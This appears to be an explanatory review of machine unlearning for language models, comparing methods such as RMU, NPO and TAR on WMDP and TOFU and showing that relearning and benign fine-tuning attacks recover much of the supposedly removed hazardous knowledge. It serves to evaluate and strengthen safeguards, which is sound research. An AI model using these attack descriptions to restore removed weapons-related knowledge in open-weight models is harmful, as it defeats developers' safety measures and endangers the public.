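# Unlearned language models with matching clean scores but different tamper resistance

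## Forget scores, utility scores and a first matched pair

Machine unlearning alters a trained machine-learning model so that it loses some of what it learned and keeps the rest. For large language models, this usually means fine-tuning, a further, shorter round of training that adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that hold what it learned from text). The idea came from privacy law, because European and Californian rules give people a right to have their data deleted, and nobody can delete data from a neural network the way they would delete a row from a database. More recently, researchers have used the same techniques to try to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as how to engineer viruses or write software exploits.

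An unlearning run starts from a forget set, which holds examples of the material the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. The original model, which has both kinds of knowledge, is called the reference model. Ideally, the developer would train a second model from scratch on everything except the unwanted material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls this an oracle model. But training an oracle takes about as much compute as training the reference model did, and someone must first find every unwanted document, so unlearning methods try to approximate the oracle with fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. The paper also distinguishes two meanings of "unlearning". In privacy work, the forget set is the exact list of records to erase. When the target is a capability, the forget set is only a sample of the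 subject, and the method has to generalise from it, for example from a set of virology papers to the rest of virology.

Developers who publish their weights have a particular reason to want unlearning. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can screen requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model on their own hardware without those controls. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak substitute, because adversarial prompts get round refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the knowledge is safer even after someone has defeated its refusals. Its threat model leaves out fine-tuning after unlearning, because a company that keeps its weights can always unlearn as the last step before it serves the model. A publisher of open weights can't rely on this, because whoever downloads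 the model can carry out a relearning attack, which means fine-tuning the weights to bring back knowledge or ability that the developer removed or hid. Tamper resistance is how low the model's score on the forgotten material stays under a stated set and budget of changes to its weights or its activations, the internal values that the network computes as it processes text.

### The two clean scores

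Most papers judge unlearning by two clean scores, which researchers measure with ordinary questions before anyone alters the weights again. The forget score is how well the model does on the material it is meant to forget, so lower is better. The utility score is how well it does on everything it is meant to keep.

The usual forget score for hazardous subjects is accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The model's answer is the letter it rates most probable, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most sensitive facts and ask about their precursors, neighbours and components. To check that WMDP also reflects knowledge of the sensitive facts, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on the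 private and public questions was similar both before and after unlearning. They are more confident in low scores than in high ones, because a model near 25% probably lacks the knowledge, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan.

The utility score is usually accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, where guessing again scores 25%. An average over so many subjects can stay high even if the model gets much worse at a few of them. Li and colleagues found that CUT, a close relative of their main unlearning method, preserved the model's knowledge of college biology and college computer science but removed much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

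Neither score means much without the other. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, and used accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the forget score. One method lowered that score from 44.6% to 24.3%, but it also lowered MMLU from 58.6% to 24.7%, which means the model was guessing on both tests. Another method lowered the cybersecurity score to 27.0% and left MMLU at 57.4%.

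The other relevant benchmark is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which uses GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Since these authors do not exist, a pretrained model should know nothing about them. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs produces a reference model. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors produces an oracle, and this takes very little compute.

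TOFU's utility score combines nine numbers, which come from three measures each computed on three sets of questions. The measures are the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap with it, and the preference for it over false answers. The question sets cover the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), whose software toolkit many later comparisons use, gives the combination as a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any of the nine numbers is close to zero. Chen and colleagues ran the same toolkit but describe the score as a geometric mean. This discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between models evaluated with the same scorer.

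The forget score in the TOFU example below is extraction strength, or ES. It measures how much of a correct answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

ES = 1 − k / |y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to reproduce the rest. If an answer has 40 tokens and the model needs the first 30, the ES is 0.25. A score of 1 means that the model reproduces the whole answer from the question alone. Even an oracle scores a little above zero, presumably because it can often guess the last word or two of a sentence from the rest.

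ES is better validated than most such measures. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the forget-set facts and 30 without, then measured how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups. ES scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also tested how well each metric held up when they compressed unlearned models or let them relearn, and ES ranked first overall. But it scored only 0.68 on the relearning test, where 1 would mean that unlearned models regained their score no faster than an oracle does. ES therefore still passed models that had kept something that helped them relearn.

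A lower forget score is also not always better. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU, and gradient difference came first when the ranking counted only forgetting and utility. It fell to last when they added a measure of how closely the model resembles an oracle under privacy attacks, because it pushes the forgotten answers far below the level of a model that never saw them.

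### The standard losses

Unlearning methods differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Most losses sum a term for the forget set and a term for the retain set.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method and has only the first term. Ordinary training lowers the model's error in predicting the next token, whereas gradient ascent raises that error on the forget set. The error has no upper limit, so the updates stay large even after the model has lost the material. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) documents the result, which it calls catastrophic collapse, in which utility soon drops to zero and the model produces gibberish. Gradient difference keeps the ascent on forget text and adds ordinary training on retain text to preserve utility.

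Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO) as a fix. For each forget example, the loss is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the current model gives to the forgotten answer divided by the probability the reference model gave it, and β is a positive constant. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor equals 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so an example contributes little to the update once the model no longer produces the answer. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

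Maximum entropy, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues test, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on forget text. The model trains as usual on retain text.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, acts on the model's activations, whereas the other losses act on its outputs. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations for forget text towards a random direction and penalises differences from the reference model's activations on retain text. Dorna and colleagues' implementation updates weights only in that layer and the two before it.

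All of these losses depend on how the model behaves on forget text with its current weights. Neither the losses nor the clean scores measure how it would behave after further training.

### Matched pairs and recovered share

A matched pair is two models with nearly equal forget scores and nearly equal utility scores, compared after the same relearning attack. The forget score that each has after the attack is its post-attack score. Because benchmarks use different scales, it helps to express the result as a fraction of what unlearning had taken away:

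recovered share = (post-attack score − clean forget score) / (reference model's score − clean forget score)

A share of 0 means the attack recovered none of the lost accuracy, and a share of 1 means it recovered all of it. In the Zephyr-7B experiment, RMU, the method that preserved MMLU, had lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for a single pass over retain data that contained none of the forget set. Accuracy rose to 42.4%, so the recovered share is (42.4 − 27.0) / (44.6 − 27.0), or about 88%. The same fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the reference model, which had never undergone unlearning, to 43.0%, which was only 0.6 points above the unlearned model.

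The recovered share may count new learning as recovery when an attack includes the forgotten material itself, because a model that had never seen the subject would also learn from that material. Running the same attack on an oracle measures how much of the rise comes from new learning.

### Three models on TOFU

Chen and colleagues ran that control on LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with about 3 billion weights. They compared an oracle with models unlearned by RMU and by NPO, and fine-tuned each for one pass over retain data, forget data, or both. The figures are averages over the three sizes of forget set.

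| Model | Clean ES | Clean utility | ES after retain data | ES after forget data | ES after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.064 | 0.658 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.664 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.663 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |

The three models have similar clean scores. Utility differs by at most 0.006 and ES by at most 0.028. RMU has the lowest ES, lower even than the oracle, which never trained on the forgotten authors. Fine-tuning on both sets raises their ES by very different amounts. The oracle gains about 0.02, which is the effect of one pass over this data on a model that has not seen it before. NPO gains roughly ten times as much, and RMU gains 0.70. Utility stays between 0.651 and 0.664 throughout, so damage to the models during the attack cannot explain the gap.

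Chen and colleagues give no ES for the reference model on TOFU, so the recovered share can't be calculated exactly. But ES cannot exceed 1, so using 1 for the reference model gives a minimum recovered share of 74% for RMU and 22% for NPO.

The order of the two unlearned models depends on the attack. After fine-tuning on forget data alone, RMU has the lower ES, 0.139 against 0.175. This reversal is slight, since RMU also started lower and the two rose by nearly the same amount (0.085 and 0.093). The contrast between attacks is clearer for the largest forget set, 20 authors. Training on the forget data raised the RMU model from 0.034 to 0.075, and the oracle also finished at 0.075. The two would look equally resistant from that attack alone, but training on both sets raised the same RMU model to 0.810 and left the oracle at 0.075.

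The amount of training could be part of the explanation, since the forget set is at most a tenth of the data and one pass over it is a much shorter attack than one pass over everything. But it can't be all of it. With 20 authors to forget, the retain data makes up nine tenths of the pairs in the combined attack, yet one pass over it raised RMU's ES only from 0.034 to 0.058. The larger recovery occurred only when the attack used the forgotten and retained pairs together.

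The clean scores match least closely for the smallest forget set, where NPO starts at an ES of 0.119 and RMU at 0.075, and most closely for the middle one, which covers 10 authors. There, clean ES is 0.061 for the oracle, 0.054 for RMU and 0.070 for NPO, with utility within 0.005 across all three. After training on both sets, the ES figures are 0.077, 0.733 and 0.259, so a mismatch in clean scores does not explain the gap in the averages. Chen and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 are not very reliable, but RMU ends far above NPO on all three sizes of forget set. The smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B model is a poorer test because the two methods no longer match in average utility, which is 0.487 for NPO and 0.561 for RMU.

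### Suppression and removal

Researchers usually describe the difference between these models, whose clean scores are so close, as one of suppression versus removal. Suppression hides knowledge that the weights still hold, while removal leaves nothing that makes relearning easier than first learning. The comparison with first learning is essential because any model that can still learn will pick the subject up eventually. In a longer test by Chen and colleagues on the 1B model, with ten passes over both sets, even the oracle reached an ES of 0.365.

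Lee and colleagues argue that existing unlearning methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. RMU's fast recovery is what we would expect if they are right. Its loss requires scrambled activations on forget text, which a model could produce while still storing the facts elsewhere in the network. An attack would then only have to undo the scrambling. However, fast recovery does not prove that the facts were still stored. Some networks learn any material faster than others, and an unlearning method might leave the weights in a state from which this particular material is quick to learn again from scratch. The TOFU figures cannot distinguish that possibility from a stored copy of the facts.

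Slow recovery is just as hard to interpret. NPO's 0.281 could mean that the method erased part of the material, or hid it in a way that one pass of training only begins to undo. The 20-author case shows that resisting one attack doesn't prove erasure, since the RMU model stayed level with the oracle under one attack and produced most of the answers under another.

Tests that leave the weights unchanged have not settled the matter either. Li and colleagues tried to recover RMU's forgotten knowledge with adversarial prompts and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read an answer from the model's activations. Both methods failed, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU is robust. But Chen and colleagues, using the same base model and the same cybersecurity questions, recovered seven eighths of the lost accuracy with a training pass over retain data.

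## How relearning attacks test what a model still holds

A relearning attack is a threat, but it can also be used to measure what a model still holds. The person running it chooses the model, the training text, the number of steps (updates to the weights) and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They also choose whether to train all the weights or only a small set of added ones, as in LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The result is a curve showing how the forget score changes with the number of steps.

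In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, the attacker fine-tunes on 40 of TOFU's 400 forget examples for 64 steps. The forget score is the probability that the model gives to the forgotten answers, measured at the start and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. The recovered share is each of these scores rescaled so that 0 is the unlearned model's starting value and 1 is the reference model's value.

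*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) instead reports a single point, the accuracy recovered after fine-tuning on 50 forget documents. It gives every model the same budget and claims only to rank them at that budget. The ranking may not hold under other attacks, as the reversal between RMU and NPO on TOFU showed.

A relearning attack can mislead in two ways. It can teach the material again, so that a model that had lost the knowledge appears to have kept it. It can also be too weak or too badly tuned to recover knowledge the model still has.

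### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that guards against the first error. They start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that year instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training, and nobody could work out the year from them. In the language of information theory, the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y share no information:

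I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. They randomly split the facts into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T only, and the forget score is the model's accuracy on V.

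Since T contains no information about V, any rise in accuracy on V above chance must come from information already in the weights. Training on T can bring V back because the unlearning method treated the two groups alike. If it taught the model not to answer such questions in general, training on T undoes that for V too. The split also allows a much larger attack than usual, because more training on T doesn't teach the model more about V.

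Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP, and randomly generated birthdays for made-up people. T held 628 questions and V held 157. Many WMDP questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and capped the loss of utility at 5% of the original model's accuracy. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

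On the three sets that the model had learned in pretraining, the attack brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's. The exact measure is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same attack)

The recovery rate differs from the recovered share because it doesn't subtract the unlearned model's accuracy before the attack. Suppose the original model scores 70% and unlearning lowers that to 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a post-attack score of about 62%, which is a recovered share of 79%. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 36%. The result is still strong evidence of suppression. It also held when Deeb and Roger stopped trying to preserve the model's utility. On the event dates, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and the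 attack still restored high accuracy on V.

To check the method, they first ran the attack on a model that had never seen the made-up birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, and some of that gap probably comes from picking the best of many runs. They then trained the first half of another model's layers on the birthdays until it scored 98%, froze those layers, and ran unlearning on the second half only. The frozen layers therefore still held the birthdays, but accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%. The attack quickly raised it to 83%.

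Unlearning seems to have worked in only one case, which also involved the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on them and then unlearned them in the usual way, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question, a rate below 35% is close to the result for the model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one such dataset, but models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, so a method that resists relearning on TOFU may do worse on real hazardous knowledge.

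An earlier version of this experiment gave the opposite result. A few names appeared twice in the data with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the birthdays whichever unlearning method had been used. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

Independence is hard to guarantee in other datasets as well. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100 to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had never learned the answers to the remaining questions, yet its accuracy on them rose significantly. Perhaps it picked up regularities in how the right options were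 written. Extraction strength seems less prone to this problem, since a model can't easily guess a long answer word for word. The oracle in Chen and colleagues' comparison gained at most about 0.02 from any of the three attacks.

Even with perfect data, low accuracy on V doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not restore the facts in V. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on one half of a skill would improve the other half.

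### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge may have none of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that uses only public information, which they call benign relearning. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model use them to write paragraphs of general background, checking that none directly answered any of the test questions. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on this text, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10.

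The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, each applied through LoRA, lowered the score to 1.67, 1.09 and 1.00. Benign relearning raised all three to between 5.08 and 5.20, recovering 83% to 85% of the lost score. Part of this rise may be recovered fluency, since replies from an unlearned model could be garbled and a grader will prefer a readable answer even if it contains no more knowledge.

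Their other experiments avoid this problem by looking for particular words. In one, they unlearned the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. The model produced her name again. In a similar TOFU experiment, the attack recovered book titles that were absent from the relearning text. Its success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning, but fell with further unlearning or when the attack ran for more than 40 steps.

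Hu and colleagues explain these results with a toy example. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to produce "Mark" again, although the new text didn't contain that name. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, the pair returned in 8% of outputs after 7 steps and in all of them after 17, but with a single repetition it never returned. They interpret this to mean that unlearning made each name less likely but left the link between them in place, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

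### Topic and syntax

An attacker may not need text on the forgotten topic to recover what a model has unlearned. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for benign relearning, sorted relearning texts into high, medium and low relevance and found that more relevant text led to more recovery. But in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the three sets of text differed in size. BLUR trained for one pass over each, so larger sets gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result at any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, Latin filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

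They then compared topic and syntax directly on TOFU. The target was a group of questions asking for the full names of fictitious authors that a Llama 2 model had unlearned. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the smallest number of single-character edits, d, that turns one string into the other:

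similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer string)

The same-form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic set. The same-form set restored more names under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while the same-topic set restored none even after many. This is surprising because the same-topic questions are about the same authors and contain the missing names. The same-form questions are about other authors and contain nothing about the targets, so the restored names must have come from the weights, as in the test with T and V.

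Yoon and colleagues also examined the gradients, the directions in which each text pushes the weights during training. In the unlearned model, text with the same form as the forgotten questions pushed the weights in much the same direction as those questions would. This suggests that unlearning partly taught the model to avoid a type of sentence. When they paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning, benign relearning recovered much less.

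Their explanation fits Deeb and Roger's MMLU results, where T and V covered different subjects but shared a multiple-choice format. It also fits Feng and colleagues' finding that relearning tends to need fewer examples when its format matches the unlearning format. But TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, and syntax may matter less for a varied collection of scientific papers. Topic still had some effect in Hu and colleagues' toy example, where lists of female first names restored the pair in 20% of outputs and gibberish restored it in 9%.

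### Eight methods under eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods and saved eight versions of the model from each. They added one public model, for a total of 65. They tested these models with five input-space attacks, which search for prompts that bring the knowledge out, and six tampering attacks, which change activations or weights. The tampering attacks included pruning (setting the least important weights to zero) and fine-tuning on biology papers or on unrelated Wikipedia text.

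The previous section covered gradient difference and RMU. RMU + LAT adds adversarial changes to the activations during unlearning, and RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. Representation rerouting turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, while PB&J removes selected directions from them. ELM trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning attacks. For each method, the table shows the version that best balances forgetting and utility. MT-Bench scores are based on long answers, so they reflect fluency as well as knowledge.

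| Method | Clean forget score (WMDP biology) | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Recovered share, tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 60% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 59% | 7.1 |
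| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 54% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 63% | 7.8 |

RMU and ELM have nearly the same clean forget score and the same MMLU score, but after the attack RMU scores 57% and ELM 71%. Gradient difference and TAR are also close on every clean measure, and both have very poor fluency, but after the attack they score 67% and 36%. Che and colleagues consider TAR's resistance unremarkable because the model is so badly damaged. That is fair as a judgement of its practical value, but damage can't fully explain the resistance, since the equally damaged gradient difference model regained almost everything it had lost.

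Che and colleagues say that their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes four runs of 25 or 50. Just one step on 64 examples from the biology retain set raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Feng and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Jakub Łucki and others, in which fine-tuning on five retain examples raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so this recovery is very hard to explain as new learning.

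The results also matter for models whose weights stay private, because tampering can indicate vulnerability to prompts that nobody has found yet. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate of what prompts might achieve, but no guarantee. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text recovered less but better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompts. These findings did not transfer well to a different test of biology capabilities, where most tampering results had little predictive value.

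### Choices that change the verdict

Someone who downloads open weights can try many attacks and keep the best result, so the worst case over attacks is the natural measure of security. The average roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would need to do. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU comparison, the average extraction strength over the three attacks is 0.339 for RMU and 0.188 for NPO, a gap of 0.15. In the worst case, it is 0.755 for RMU and 0.281 for NPO, a gap about three times as large.

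In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) report average and worst-case scores for 21 open models under nine attacks. The benchmark supports unlearned models, but so far they have used it to test whether models keep refusing harmful requests. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model complies more fully. Qwen3-4B, a chat model from Alibaba, averages 0.76 after malicious attacks, while the version without chat training averages 0.84. Their worst-case scores are 0.85 and 0.89, which halves the chat model's apparent advantage.

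The worst case found also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for it. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. One fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Both models in a matched pair need the same search, because the best of 40 noisy results will usually be higher than the best of five.

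Weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, which trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, against an attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. After they tuned the defence, it reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept the score below 0.82. Similarly, after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model supplied by its developers as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Published tests range from a single training step to 10,000 steps, the length used against models with filtered pretraining data. TAR's developers tested it against 26 attacks.

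Some researchers measure the speed of recovery instead of the endpoint. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* averages the recovered share over the whole curve. Because the readings come at doubling intervals, the second step counts as much as the last 32 together, and a model that recovers early scores poorly even if another eventually recovers as much. Speed is a reasonable measure of how much work an attacker must do, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a number of steps means little without a baseline. Some defences also slow fine-tuning, which would improve the score even if the knowledge were still there.

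An oracle provides that baseline, but building one for WMDP would require a new pretraining run without the hazardous text. Most studies have therefore used substitutes, such as the split between T and V, or relearning text that omits the answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators also state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack can add.

The answer format can also change the result of a relearning attack. Feng and colleagues attacked unlearned models and scored the same biology questions in two ways. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they took the model's most probable answer letter. It did not when they compared the probabilities of the written answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Hu and colleagues likewise found that RMU models easily relearned multiple-choice questions but not sentence completions. A high score on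 answer letters may therefore overstate what an attacker has gained.

*PrivUn* (2026) argues that the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks test only the outputs of an unmodified model, and calls for a benchmark that includes relearning. BLUR standardises the relearning text, but Yoon and colleagues had to correct its step budgets. TamperBench standardises the search, the utility limit and the reporting, but its published results cover refusal, not missing knowledge.

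## Two students trained to copy the same model that never learned the material

Models unlearned by different methods can have the same clean scores but produce different outputs on forget text, so a gap after relearning might come from output differences that the forget score is too coarse to detect. Lee and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by training two models to reproduce all of an oracle's output probabilities, a much closer match than equal accuracy.

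*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed copying an oracle to avoid what it calls the missing targets problem. Gradient ascent should stop once the error on a forget example reaches that of a model that never saw it. Without an oracle nobody knows this value, and it varies between examples, so gradient ascent goes too far on some and not far enough on others. Training towards an oracle's outputs would bring each example to the right error. A developer who had an oracle would just use it, so the paper estimates the oracle's outputs by predicting how a change in the training data would change a model's outputs. In tests on image classifiers, the estimates worked nearly as well as a real oracle.

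Lee and colleagues used a real oracle, a model that never learned the material, so their experiment is the most favourable case for any method that unlearns by training a model's outputs.

### The two settings

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues distilled the oracle into two students with the same architecture, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights.

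The loss for both students was the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given stretch of text x, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v | x) · log [ p(v | x) / q(v | x) ]

Here p is the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token v, q is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training minimizes the average divergence over many stretches of text. The divergence is zero only if the teacher and student give every token the same probability, and a value near zero means their predictions are almost the same. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, their probabilities for any one token differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

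Lee and colleagues ran the experiment once with languages and once with arithmetic. They pretrained all the reference and oracle models themselves, using scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 architecture.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | about 100 million weights | about 300 million weights |
| Kept | English | addition and subtraction |
| Forgotten | Korean | multiplication and division |
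| Reference model's pretraining | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | about 100 million tokens, a quarter arithmetic and the rest English |
| Oracle's pretraining | 1 billion tokens of English | about 100 million tokens, an eighth addition and subtraction and the rest English |
| Distillation | one pass over English and Korean in equal parts | up to 1,000 steps on the reference model's mixture |
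| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens, a quarter multiplication and division and the rest English |

The arithmetic data consists of equations and short word problems, with whole numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. English text replaced multiplication and division in the oracle's training data, so addition and subtraction made up the same proportion as in the reference model's data. The reference model correctly answered 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems.

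For language, the measure is the average loss on half a million tokens of unseen text in each language, where lower is better. The reference model's loss was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7% in English and 3% in Korean. The English and Korean figures aren't directly comparable because a token may cover a different amount of text in each language. But 0.7% is low, and these are weak language models.

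Distillation lasted far longer than an ordinary unlearning run. Lee and colleagues' maximum entropy run for arithmetic took 10 steps, whereas the students trained for as many as 1,000, the length of the reference model's entire pretraining. This gave the students ample time to overwrite what their weights held, if matching outputs alone could do that. In both settings, the distillation loss fell close to zero for both students.

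### Relearning

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on forget data. They repeated each attack at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and measured the forget score every five steps. At each measurement, they took the attack's best result across all learning rates as the worst case, so the search was the same for every model.

The student that started from the reference model relearned quickly in both settings. The student that started from random weights relearned much more slowly, at about the same rate as the oracle. The order was the same in the worst case and at every learning rate, so a badly chosen learning rate for one of the models can't explain the difference.

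Even the oracle reaches about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under this attack, which is unsurprising because there are only 400 products of two numbers up to 20. The evidence for retained knowledge is therefore the gap between the oracle and the student that started from the reference model.

The two students had the same teacher, loss, data and architecture, and ended with nearly the same outputs. They started from different weights, so something in the reference model's weights must have remained after distillation and made relearning faster. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's outputs while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

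The student that started from random weights also rules out the simpler explanation that training on Korean text was itself enough to give a student an advantage. Half of its language training text was Korean, as for the other student, but its targets were the predictions of a teacher that didn't know Korean. It had little or no advantage over an oracle that had never trained on Korean.

In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a later personal essay, one of the team suggests a mechanism. The weights a network learns for prediction support many abilities at once. Training on outputs can disconnect an ability without dismantling the structure behind it, and reconnecting that structure through fine-tuning is then easier than building a new one. The essay gives no formal argument for this, but it cites related work on "subliminal learning", where the effect of training on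 a teacher's outputs also depends on the student's starting weights. In that work, a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data only if the two started from the same weights.

For Korean, part of the surviving structure might simply be useful internal representations of Korean characters, which the reference model had learned and the oracle had little reason to learn. This explanation works less well for arithmetic, where the gap also appeared, because the oracle had already learned to handle digits through addition and subtraction.

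### How far the inference holds

The student matches the oracle closely but not exactly, and forward KL penalizes one kind of leftover knowledge especially lightly. Suppose the oracle gives the correct Korean token a probability of 0.1% and the student gives it 1%, with the other tokens' probabilities scaled down to fit. The student is ten times as likely to produce the correct token, but the divergence is only about 0.007. The student's outputs could therefore contain traces of Korean even if the average divergence is small.

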